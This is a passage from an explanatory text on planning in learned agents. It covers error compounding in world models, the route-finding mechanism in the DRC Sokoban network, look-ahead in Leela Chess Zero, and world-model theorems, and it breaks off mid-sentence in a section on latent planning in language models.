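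An unfamiliar situation should favour planning, as it did for the model-based rat when the food moved. The researchers therefore tested agents in new mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man. Even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, search improved the scores only somewhat, and they stayed well below those of agents trained directly on such mazes. Unlike the rat, which could follow every route to its end, MuZero has to stop early and rely on learned values, which may also be wrong in an unfamiliar maze.

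### When the model is wrong

A learned model's mistakes can compound in a rollout because each prediction becomes the input for the next. Suppose a model predicts the next state correctly with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never recovers from one. The chance that a rollout is still correct after k steps is then p^k.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of being correct after 10 steps | Longest rollout with at least an even chance of being correct |
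|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 692 steps |

A model that predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time is a poor guide to what will happen 20 steps ahead.

Robots' positions are rarely exactly right or wrong, so for them the size of the error matters more. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the standard bound. If each step adds an error of at most ε, and the model magnifies existing differences by at most a factor of L per step, then

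error after K steps ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1))

Suppose the model's error at each step, ε, is at most 1 millimetre. If differences between states can grow by a factor L of 1.2 per step, the total error could reach 7.4 millimetres after 5 steps and 187 after 20. If L is 0.8, differences shrink and the total error can never exceed 5 millimetres. How far ahead a search can usefully look therefore depends on the task as well as on the model's accuracy, since a ball rolling into a bowl is easier to predict than one balanced on a ridge.

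Search makes a model's errors more harmful because it looks for the best predicted outcome, and some outcomes look good only because the model is wrong. If a model of a large maze wrongly predicts a huge reward on 1 route in 100, independently for each route, an agent that considers only one route has a 1 per cent chance of being misled. An agent that compares 100 routes and chooses the best has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of being misled, so a more thorough search is more likely to fail here.

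*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same effect in latent planners, which concentrate on action sequences whose outcomes the model happens to overestimate. These sequences may be unlike anything in the training data. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* argues that a lower average prediction error therefore need not mean better control, because the average covers the situations in the data rather than those the planner's search favours.

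MuZero's results fit this account. In Go, its learned model performed as well as AlphaZero's perfect one, even in searches 100 times longer than those in training. In Atari, where the learned model was probably less accurate, the benefit of more search levelled off at about 100 simulations. Hamrick and colleagues found that using 625 simulations per move instead of the usual number lowered the median score by 4.7 points.

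Errors in the values can be just as harmful. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of its probability, scores collapsed, even with a perfect simulator. The agent had seldom taken the improbable actions in training, so its values for the resulting states were unreliable, and the new search picked whichever action had the highest estimated value. In AlphaZero's selection rule, P therefore both saves time and keeps the search among positions that the network can evaluate reliably.

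### Keeping errors under control

The simplest way to limit model error is to imagine only a few steps and use a learned value for the rest, as Dreamer does. Stopping after d steps multiplies any error in that value by γ^d, where γ is the discount factor, so a deeper search depends less on the value but more on the model. The best depth balances these two sources of error, and it increases as the model improves.

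Replanning also helps, by preventing old prediction errors from growing. In model predictive control, the agent carries out only the first part of its plan, observes where it has ended up and plans again. In the example with L = 1.2, a robot that replans every 5 steps never acts on a prediction that is more than 7.4 millimetres out. Replanning doesn't make the model more accurate, and it can't help after an irreversible mistake, such as pushing a Sokoban box into a corner.

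Designers can also change what the model learns. MuZero's model is trained to predict several steps in a row, which penalises errors that build up. *SkyJEPA* (2026) compared two models of a flying quadrotor, one that predicted the drone's measured state directly and one that predicted in a latent space. When the models had to continue from their own predictions instead of the true states, the latent model deteriorated less over long rollouts. Dreamer 4 slightly corrupts the past images that its world model receives, which makes the model less sensitive to flaws in images it generated itself.

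To stop an agent from exploiting the model's errors, designers can keep it close to the behaviour in the model's training data. Dreamer 4's training penalises the policy for straying too far from a policy trained to imitate human players. The penalty also discourages good strategies that the recorded players never used. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that the available remedies help, but none eliminates compounding error.

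## Can a network learn to plan without being given a world model?

MuZero and Dreamer each contain a component trained to predict the results of actions. The *DRC*, a DeepMind network that plays Sokoban, has no such component and no built-in search, and it learned from reward alone. Researchers have since found planned routes for the boxes in its internal activity and worked out much of how the network constructs them.

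### Why a wrong push matters

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a small warehouse one square at a time and has to push every box onto a target. When it walks into a box, the box moves one square in the same direction, as long as that square is free. The agent cannot pull boxes. Most levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 area.

The map below shows part of an imaginary level. The box has to stay on the numbered squares, which keeps the example small, but the agent can also walk around the outside.

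| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | wall | wall | 6 |
| 7 (box) | 8 | wall | 9 (target) |

Pushing the box right would move it towards the target but make the level unsolvable. On square 8 the box would have a wall above it and another on its right. To push it left, the agent would have to stand where the right-hand wall is, and to push it down, where the upper wall is. The box has to go through squares 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 instead, which takes seven pushes. In a full level, an agent may make such a push long before its effect becomes obvious, which is why researchers often use Sokoban to study planning.

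### A network that learns from reward

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory consists of grids of numbers laid out like the board. Each grid is called a *channel*, and the most studied version has three layers with 32 channels each. The layers are *convolutional*, which means that the same small set of weights, called a *kernel*, updates every square using the activity on that square and its neighbours. The layers are also recurrent, so their activity carries over from one move to the next.

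Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times:

s_t = f(f(f(s_t−1, i_t), i_t), i_t)

Here s_t is the activity in all the layers at move t, i_t is the network's encoding of the board, and f is one pass through the three layers. Researchers call each pass a *tick*. The final part of the network then turns this activity into a probability for each direction of movement and an estimate of value.

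Training was model-free, so the network never had to predict the next board. It received a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for getting a box onto a target. It lost 1 for moving a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A rival that simulated rollouts with a learned model solved 84 per cent in the same setup. But a large network with no recurrence solved 96 per cent, so a high solve rate is weak evidence of planning. Guez and colleagues therefore also tested whether the DRC could handle unfamiliar problems and benefit from extra computing time, as they would expect of a planner. After training on levels with four boxes, it lost only 3.5 per cent in performance on levels with seven. It also solved about 5 per cent more of a harder set of levels when the researchers held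 the agent still for up to ten steps at the start while the network kept running.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and found that six such "thinking steps" gave a gain of 4.7 per cent. The network could solve some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the agent put its first box on a target in those levels about four steps too early, which suggests that it took an easy reward and blocked the rest of the level.

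The network also sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. Forcing it to take six thinking steps removed about three-quarters of these early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with a lower penalty for standing still than for moving, it stood still more often, but the total number of steps it spent pausing or circling stayed about the same. These results are good evidence that circling gives the network time to compute. They don't show what it computes, since a complicated set of habits might also take several ticks to choose a move.

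### Reading and changing the plan

Bush and colleagues used the linear probes described earlier to look for plans in the network's activity. For each square, the probes had to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after the episode had ended.

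The probes did far better than baseline probes that were given only the board. A probe that read the activity for a single square did almost as well as one that also read the eight squares around it, so the network stores its prediction for a square at the matching place in its own grid. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with flaws such as a missing step.

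The paths developed over several ticks. Some grew forwards from a box, others grew backwards from a target, and several could grow at the same time. In some levels, the network first represented a short, blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one, or changed which box would go to which target. Over five thinking steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan predicted what the agent later did with steadily increasing accuracy.

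In the steering experiment described earlier, Bush and colleagues tried to make the agent take the longer of two paths on 200 levels. On another 200, they tried to steer a box along the longer of two routes to its target. The table shows how often the agent solved the level the long way when they changed one layer at a time.

| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe patterns | Agent's path: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
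|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied widely, and some patterns must have redirected the agent often. The researchers had also designed simple levels for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 tests used difficult standard levels and had more mixed results. Their probe for box movements predicted over 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps ahead. Changing the activity that the probe read altered the agent's action as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases, or 82.5 per cent if any of the three other directions counted as a success. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 7.1 and 20.7 per cent. The network's plan therefore seems to be mainly about where the boxes should go.

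Bush and colleagues also tracked the network during training and found that it began to benefit reliably from thinking steps only once the probes could decode its plans well. This is a correlation, but it would be surprising if the plans were unrelated to the benefit.

### How the network finds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without a probe. They call 59 of the network's 96 channels *path channels*, most of which represent movement in particular directions. High activity on a square of a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Some channels represent moves in roughly the next ten steps and others represent later ones. This lets the network plan to push one box right from a square and, later, another box down from the same square.

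Kernels connect these channels. In the "box right" channel, one kernel extends a route forwards from a box by spreading activity from each square to the square on its right. Another extends a route backwards from a target by spreading activity to the left. Weaker kernels pass activity between channels for different directions, so a route can turn, but it tends to go straight until something blocks it.

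The table shows in simplified form how this would work on the map above. Each entry is a direction in which the network represents pushing the box from a square.

| Stage | Spreading from the box | Spreading from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 up, 7 right | 6 down |
| 2 | 5 up, 8 right | 4 down |
| 3 | 1 right; "8 right" turns negative at the wall | 3 right |
| 4 | 2 right; negative activity reaches "7 right" | route joined |

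At first, the network represents both ways of moving the box from square 7. The route to the right meets a wall, which produces negative activity. The same kernels that extend a route carry this activity back along it, so "7 right" weakens. Channels for different directions on the same square also inhibit each other, so "7 up" now suppresses "7 right". Meanwhile, the two ends of the longer route meet, and the agent pushes the box up. In the real network, these processes overlap and activity changes gradually.

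The arrangement resembles the spacetime attractor, where connections also encode which places are adjacent, and incompatible options inhibit each other. But the DRC uses the same kernels everywhere and gets the wall positions from the board, so it can handle a new level without new connections.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the role of negative activity in a level of 20 by 20 squares. The network extended a route back from the target, but after passing a junction the route turned and ran into a wall, so the network abandoned that branch and found the correct one. When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad branch and represented a route straight through the wall. They made the same kind of change in cases from 512 levels where a planned step had weakened sharply next to a square with negative activity. This stopped the step from weakening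 85.1 per cent of the time in the channels for later moves, and 48.9 per cent of the time in the channels for the next few moves, where negative activity also comes from competition between directions.

### How much do the path channels explain?

The researchers tested how much the network relies on what these channels store. They erased the activity that a group of channels had carried over from earlier moves and let the network recompute it from the previous board alone.

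| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row compares erasing equal numbers of channels, because erasing more would probably do more harm whatever they contained. In that comparison, losing path channels was about four times as damaging.

The researchers also tried to change the agent's next move by altering the channels' activity, across 10,000 moves. This worked 86.3 per cent of the time with the box-movement channels, slightly better than with the earlier probe, but only 53.2 per cent of the time with the agent-movement channels, partly because these matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

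Understanding how the DRC plans also suggested a partial fix for one of its failures. The network was trained on small boards, and on much larger ones its planned routes fade after 10 to 15 squares. The researchers reasoned that stronger weights would carry a route further. When they multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's activity by 1.2, it solved a 40-by-40 level it had previously failed. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but an appendix shows that at 1.4 the network got stuck in a loop on this level. The fix therefore works only within a narrow range, and it stops working as levels get larger still.

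Four other DRCs, trained separately, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run. The account is still incomplete, because the researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels and don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square can also change the network's plan for no apparent reason.

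### Is this search?

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not do this. They saw the network replace one plan with another but did not find two plans represented at once, and they failed to train a probe to read the value of each plan. The number of thinking steps the network needed for a level also did not match the amount of work the level required from A*, a standard search algorithm.

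The later study answers the first of these objections. In a level with two equally good routes to a target, both were visible in the path channels on the first tick, and the slightly stronger one then suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the channels for the two directions, both routes stayed active. The network can therefore represent competing routes at once, at least briefly, and has a mechanism for choosing between them.

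It is less clear what the network compares when it chooses between routes. In one test, it started with two nearly finished routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each missing two squares. It chose the longer one because activity along that route reached the target more strongly. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network usually finds short routes because they take less time to join up, and the path channels don't seem to represent a penalty for each step.

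This doesn't rule out search. Breadth-first search also accepts the first route that reaches the goal, without giving any route a value. The DRC's method is less systematic, but it generates alternatives, rejects those that hit obstacles and selects among the rest. That counts as search in the broad sense of comparing possible futures, but not under the 2024 definition, because the network doesn't appear to choose by predicted reward. In the wall experiment, the network no longer rejected a blocked route when it lacked the signal that the route was blocked. This also strengthens the case that the network meets Bush and colleagues' condition of evaluating its plans, which they had supported mainly with examples.

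Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the DRC a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. They argue that activity in the path channels acts much like a value, because it spreads back from targets and obstacles. The evidence for this is weaker than for the route-finding mechanism, because the activity differs from the reward in training and they can't yet explain how the network orders its work on the four boxes.

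### AI agents repeat the investigation

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents the question that Bush and colleagues had studied. Each team had six agents, which were built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and worked in a simulated research community called Station. The agents received the game and a trained network, but had no access to the original paper or the internet. Du and Chung divided the original paper's results into 11 findings, and counted a finding as recovered only if the team's final report stated it and gave evidence for it.

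Over three runs, the teams recovered an average of 8.33 findings, or 75.8 per cent. They recovered nearly all the findings about what probes can read, but only about 60 per cent of those about how plans form and what happens when researchers change them. They did not discover that routes grow from both ends.

The study was mainly a test of the AI agents, but it also gives the original results some support, since the teams had to run their own experiments. That support is not fully independent, because Stephen Chung was an author of both papers, and Bush and colleagues' paper may have been in some of the models' training data, since it appeared before their knowledge cutoffs. The study doesn't settle whether the DRC searches, because it scored the agents on whether their conclusions matched Bush and colleagues'.

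### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

The DRC's kernels encode part of a world model, since they link each push to the square where the box will end up. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must encode something similar. Their result applies to agents that choose an action based on a goal and the current situation. A goal may be a sequence of many steps in a fixed order, or a choice between two such sequences.

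The proof shows how to work out the agent's world model from its choices. Suppose the rat in the four-box maze can now walk back to the start room, and the floor is slippery, so an attempt to go west succeeds 80 per cent of the time. An observer who doesn't know this figure offers the rat a choice between two goals. Each goal requires a different first action, followed by ten attempts to go west. The rat achieves one goal if at most k of those attempts succeed, and the other if more than k do.

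If k is 7, the chance of more than seven successes is 68 per cent, so a perfect agent chooses the goal of more than k successes. If k is 8, the chance of at most eight successes is 62 per cent, so it chooses the goal of at most k. Because the agent switches at 8 out of 10, the observer can infer that the probability of success is about 0.8. The observer needs to see only the rat's first action each time, and could reconstruct the whole table of transitions by asking similar questions about every state and action.

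Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate δ. The agent must achieve every goal of up to n steps with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the reconstructed probability is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability of the transition. With P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.06 of the truth. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible (δ = 0.9) would reveal the probability about as accurately if it did so for goals of 1,001 steps. An agent that is good only at goals for the very next step need not reveal anything about the transitions, as Richens and colleagues also proved.

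The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent sees the full state, can get from any state to any other, and always chooses the same action in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. It also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

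None of this shows that the agent plans. An observer could also reconstruct a world model from a huge table that listed the right first action for every goal and situation, yet looking up an answer involves no prediction of consequences. Such a table would be impossibly large for most environments, so a real agent probably computes some of its answers. But the theorem concerns only the information in an agent's choices, so it doesn't establish how or when the agent uses that information, or whether it compares alternatives.

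The theorem doesn't apply directly to the DRC either. The network has only one kind of goal, getting boxes onto targets, and can't be given another. Sokoban also violates the assumption that every state is reachable from every other, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. The evidence that the DRC has learned part of a world model comes from its kernels and the experiments on them.

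## Does a chess network look ahead within a single pass?

When Leela Chess Zero plays without its usual tree search, its network makes only one pass through its 15 layers before each move, whereas the DRC runs through its layers several times. The network takes a chess position as input and gives each legal move a probability. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that in some positions the network represents a move the player will make later and uses it to choose the current one, all within that single pass.

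### How Leela picks a move

Leela's network is a transformer. In a language model, a transformer processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each square has a list of 768 numbers, which at first mainly describes the piece on that square and is then updated by every layer.

Each layer first moves information between squares, then processes each square separately in a *feed-forward* step. The information is moved by 24 *attention heads* in each layer. Each head computes a 64-by-64 table of weights, which set how much information each square takes from every other square. After the last layer, the network scores each move using the numbers at only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands (the *target square*). It then converts the scores of the legal moves into probabilities.

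The network learned by imitating the results of tree searches guided by an earlier Leela network. A slightly smaller version that played from these probabilities alone had a rating of over 2,600 on the website Lichess. As with Ruoss and colleagues' searchless transformer, strong play doesn't show whether the network looks ahead or only recognises moves that tend to be good in similar positions.

### The square of the third move

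In studies of Leela, each player's turn counts as one move, so the player who starts makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4, the target square of the third move.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that had one winning first move and a solution at least three moves long. They removed any puzzle in which a much smaller network gave more than 10 per cent probability to any of the player's correct moves. From the rest, they kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50 per cent probability and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

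For activation patching, the researchers paired each puzzle with an altered board, made by adding, removing or moving one piece. They chose changes that made Leela stop favoring the winning move but hardly affected the smaller network, so that the changes would matter for tactical reasons that are hard to see. They then copied Leela's activity on the altered board into its run on the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time.

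In the early layers, patching had the largest effect at the altered square, the only place where the two inputs differed. In the last layers, it had the largest effect at the target of the first move, where the network reads off that move's score. In the layers between, patching the target of the third move also had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. Among the other 61 squares, the strongest effect averaged 0.55.

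The *odds* of a move are its probability p divided by 1 − p, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A move with a probability of 50 per cent has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. Lowering the log odds by 1.88 gives

new odds = e^−1.88 ≈ 0.153

new probability = 0.153 / (1 + 0.153) ≈ 0.13

A reduction of 1.88 in log odds lowers the move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent, while a reduction of 0.55 would lower it only to about 37 per cent. The fall depends on the starting probability, so the same reduction of 1.88 takes a move from 90 per cent to about 58.

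Activity on h4 can affect the choice of a knight move to g6 only if information passes from h4 to g6. Attention head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) often carries this information. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, the largest of the head's 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 to 18 per cent. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect.

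Other heads seem to help compute what the third move would achieve. The researchers found 22 heads that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that mostly connect squares a bishop's move apart and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from there. In puzzles with solutions longer than three moves, the researchers blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of its target square. The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces in the same way had little effect, so general damage to the network is unlikely to explain the drop.

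Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move's target. For each square y, it computes

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t)

where h_y is the network's activity at y, h_t is the activity at the first move's target, and U and V are tables of learned weights. The dot multiplies the two resulting lists entry by entry and adds up the products, much as an attention head does to set its weights. The probe chose the right square 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

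The probe shows that the network represents the third move, and patching shows that its choice of first move depends on activity at the third move's square. Together, these results are good evidence of look-ahead. In the published version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues report the same results for the network's estimate of the position's value, which uses the same 15 layers.

### What the choice of puzzles leaves out

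Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, so their results don't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary games. They also left out the puzzles Leela failed, because their methods test for one particular continuation, and after a failure the network might have represented any of many wrong ones.

The selection also favoured sacrifices. The first two moves landed on the same square in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original ones, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. Almost all the effects were weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares. For L12H12 the result reversed, and zeroing the single weight had less effect than zeroing all the others. That head's role in look-ahead may be largely limited to sacrifices.

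Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play. They also could not explain why the second move, the opponent's reply, seemed to matter so little. Patching the square of that move had no comparable effect, although a player who looks ahead has to take the reply into account. The replies may have been too obvious to need much processing.

### Longer lines and alternatives

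In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to longer solutions, including 2,200 puzzles with seven-move solutions. Patching the target of the fifth move affected the first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the target of the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, had only a small effect, and a probe for that target did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Seven moves therefore seems close to the limit of what the network represents.

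The effects depended strongly on which moves landed on the same square. A later move's target square mattered most when the two moves before it had shared a square, as in a sacrifice. It mattered less when all three moves landed on different squares, and least when the player captured on the square the opponent had just moved to. This order was the same for the third and fifth moves and roughly the same for the seventh. Head L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth and seventh moves for certain patterns of squares. It was more important in lines that ended in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, was more important in lines that didn't.

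Probes could also read the opponent's moves from the network's activity, even though patching the squares involved had little effect. This partly answers the puzzle about the second move. The network represents the opponent's reply, but how it uses that information is unclear.

To study competing lines, Cruz searched about 4 million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent, and gave one continuation a high probability after each, but found only 609. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. Information about both continuations therefore affected the choice within the same pass.

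This is weaker evidence of search than it may seem. The probabilities of all the moves have to add up to 1, so anything that weakens one move helps its rivals. Two processes that each looked along one line, without exchanging information, would produce the same result. L12H12 did seem to handle the two lines separately. Their final scores compete, which is a kind of comparison, but the experiment doesn't show that the network predicts how each line would end and compares the outcomes. The groups of puzzles were also small, with 36 to 111 in each.

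### Puzzles that the network solves and then gets wrong

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised November 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied what they call *forgotten puzzles*, in which Leela's middle layers favour the right move but its final output does not.

To find which move each layer favours, they used a version of the *logit lens*. They take the network's activity after a given layer, turn off everything that later layers would add while keeping the rescaling steps between layers, and feed the result into the part of the network that normally produces the move probabilities. This requires no training, so it can't introduce chess knowledge that the network lacks. The moves it reads out are also sensible. In a tournament between the layers, which are numbered from 0 to 14, the rating rose from 351 for the input to 1,117 after layer 11, 1,670 after layer 13 and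 2,268 for the full network.

The table shows how the probabilities changed in one puzzle. Taking on f1 with the queen forces checkmate on the third move, and every other move loses.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen to c8 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

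The researchers used nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They included a forgotten puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played. Four other Leela networks also forgot solutions.

The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. Activity at the third move's target square had an unusually large effect on the right move's probability, and L12H12 carried information from that square to the first move's target square. In the puzzle above, removing that one weight lowered the probability of the queen capture from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

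The right move may appear in a middle layer for reasons other than look-ahead. In the example, the queen capture was already the favourite after layer 0, perhaps because the network favoured captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore examined 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the right move was still the favourite after layer 13. When they removed the weight in L12H12, the move stopped being the favourite in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 5.8 per cent when they removed the strongest other weight in that head. Also removing a similar weight in another head raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. Look-ahead was therefore necessary for the middle layers' answer in many of these puzzles. In the others, the information may have taken another route, or simpler preferences may have been enough.

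### Why the last layers choose a safer move

In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network replaced the right move with a quiet one, which neither captures nor gives check. This suggested that the last layers favour safe play. To measure such preferences, Sandmann and colleagues took terms for king safety and threats from an old version of Stockfish, whose programmers had written its scoring rules by hand. A layer's preference for a term c is

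preference = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and Σ adds up all the legal moves. A layer that favours moves which protect the king thus has a high preference for king safety. The last layers increasingly favoured protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then used ordinary positions instead of puzzles to calculate which direction in the network's activity would strengthen the preference for reducing threats. Pushing the activity the opposite way at layer 13 recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more than before and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

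This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes, but the steering may do more than uncover answers the network already had. With steering, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the larger set that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward bold moves, and 98.3 per cent of the forgotten solutions began with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any push towards such moves should help. The researchers found that this explained part of the effect, but three of the four safety-related terms worked better than their link with such moves would predict.

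The search used in Leela's training gave the right move in the forgotten puzzles 93.1 per cent of its visits on average, so the network's preference doesn't come from a mistake in what it was trained to imitate. Such positions are probably rare in training, and the final layer is very useful elsewhere. In the solved puzzles, the favourite move after layer 13 was right only 76.7 per cent of the time. The full program's usual search also corrects most of the mistakes. It solved 53.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles when it could examine 8 positions and 99.1 per cent when it could examine 2,048.

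In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the network estimates a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move it chose. The researchers obtained these estimates by making each move on the board and running the network again. The result therefore shows that the network can evaluate the position after the right move, but not that it had already done so when it chose. In the original position, its average estimated chance of winning was only 21.6 per cent. In the example with the queen capture, the estimate rose from 1.4 per cent before the move to 99.8 per cent after it.

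A network can contain a working look-ahead mechanism without acting on its result. In Sion's terms, the network's look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles has content, because the network represents the third move. It also has some guidance, because that information still raises the probability of the first move, though not enough to decide the choice. Anyone who assumed that the mechanism controlled the network's play would mispredict its move in all 8,648 puzzles. It would also be a mistake to conclude from the moves alone that the network had not looked ahead.

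### Could it be a collection of patterns?

Leela may have learned a very large number of tactical patterns. One might be "a knight can go to g6, a pawn has to take it, and a rook can then reach h4". A detector for this pattern would need information about h4, so patching h4 would disrupt the detector and a probe could read the square from it. So the basic patching and probing results fit this explanation too. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

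The two explanations overlap, because a detector that represents the rook's later move and uses it to choose the knight move is, in that sense, already looking ahead. They differ in how general the mechanism is. A general procedure would work out the consequences of moves in unfamiliar positions, whereas a collection of patterns would cover only positions similar to those in training.

The results are evidence against the network having a separate detector for each tactic. Head L12H12 carries information between many different pairs of squares and from the third, fifth and seventh moves. The knight, bishop and rook heads matter mainly when the later move involves their own piece. These look like reusable parts that the network can combine in different ways. But the effects depend heavily on which moves share a square and on whether the line ends in mate. Cruz composed simple positions with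 two ways to force mate in three moves. This arrangement does not occur among the 4 million Lichess puzzles, and Leela sometimes chose neither way.

Leela's value estimates also suggest that it relies on patterns rather than look-ahead, but this evidence is weaker than it appears. Even in puzzles it solved, its average estimated winning chance was 63.0 per cent before the right move and 88.6 per cent after it, whereas a player who had worked out the whole line would be equally confident at both points. But Sandmann and colleagues found that the estimate roughly matches an average over all the moves the network might play, weighted by their probabilities. A network that had found a win but might still play something else would therefore give a lower estimate before moving.

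Testing a network on unfamiliar kinds of chess is more informative. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a different network, with 270 million parameters. It consistently chose legal moves in positions very unlike its training data and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. It also partly adapted to variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, but played them less well than programs that search. So its knowledge extends beyond memorised positions. But a network can know the rules without looking ahead, and one without search would probably lose to those programs at ordinary chess too.

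The evidence best supports an explanation between the two, in which Leela combines reusable parts to follow a few familiar kinds of line. Cruz suggests testing the look-ahead on chess with slightly different rules. If researchers changed how the knight moves and retrained the network briefly, a network with a general procedure should soon handle every tactic that involves a knight, because only its knight heads would need to change. If the network relied on a collection of patterns instead, it would have to relearn those tactics one by one.

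## Do language models settle on later words before writing earlier ones?

Leela chooses a complete move in each pass, whereas a language model chooses one token, adds it to the text and runs again. The model's basic training scores it only on how well it predicts the next token. But its activity at each token remains available when it processes later ones, so it could settle on the last word of a line of verse and then write towards that word. This would be *latent planning*, in which the plan exists in the model's activity but not in its text.

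### Why next-token training can reward preparation

During training, a model predicts the next token at every position in a passage, and the training process adds up the errors:

total error = ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_n

Here ℓ_i is the error at position i. At position 8, attention heads can take information from position 3, so changing how the model processes position 3 can change ℓ_8 as well as ℓ_3. The training signal for position i is therefore also a sum:

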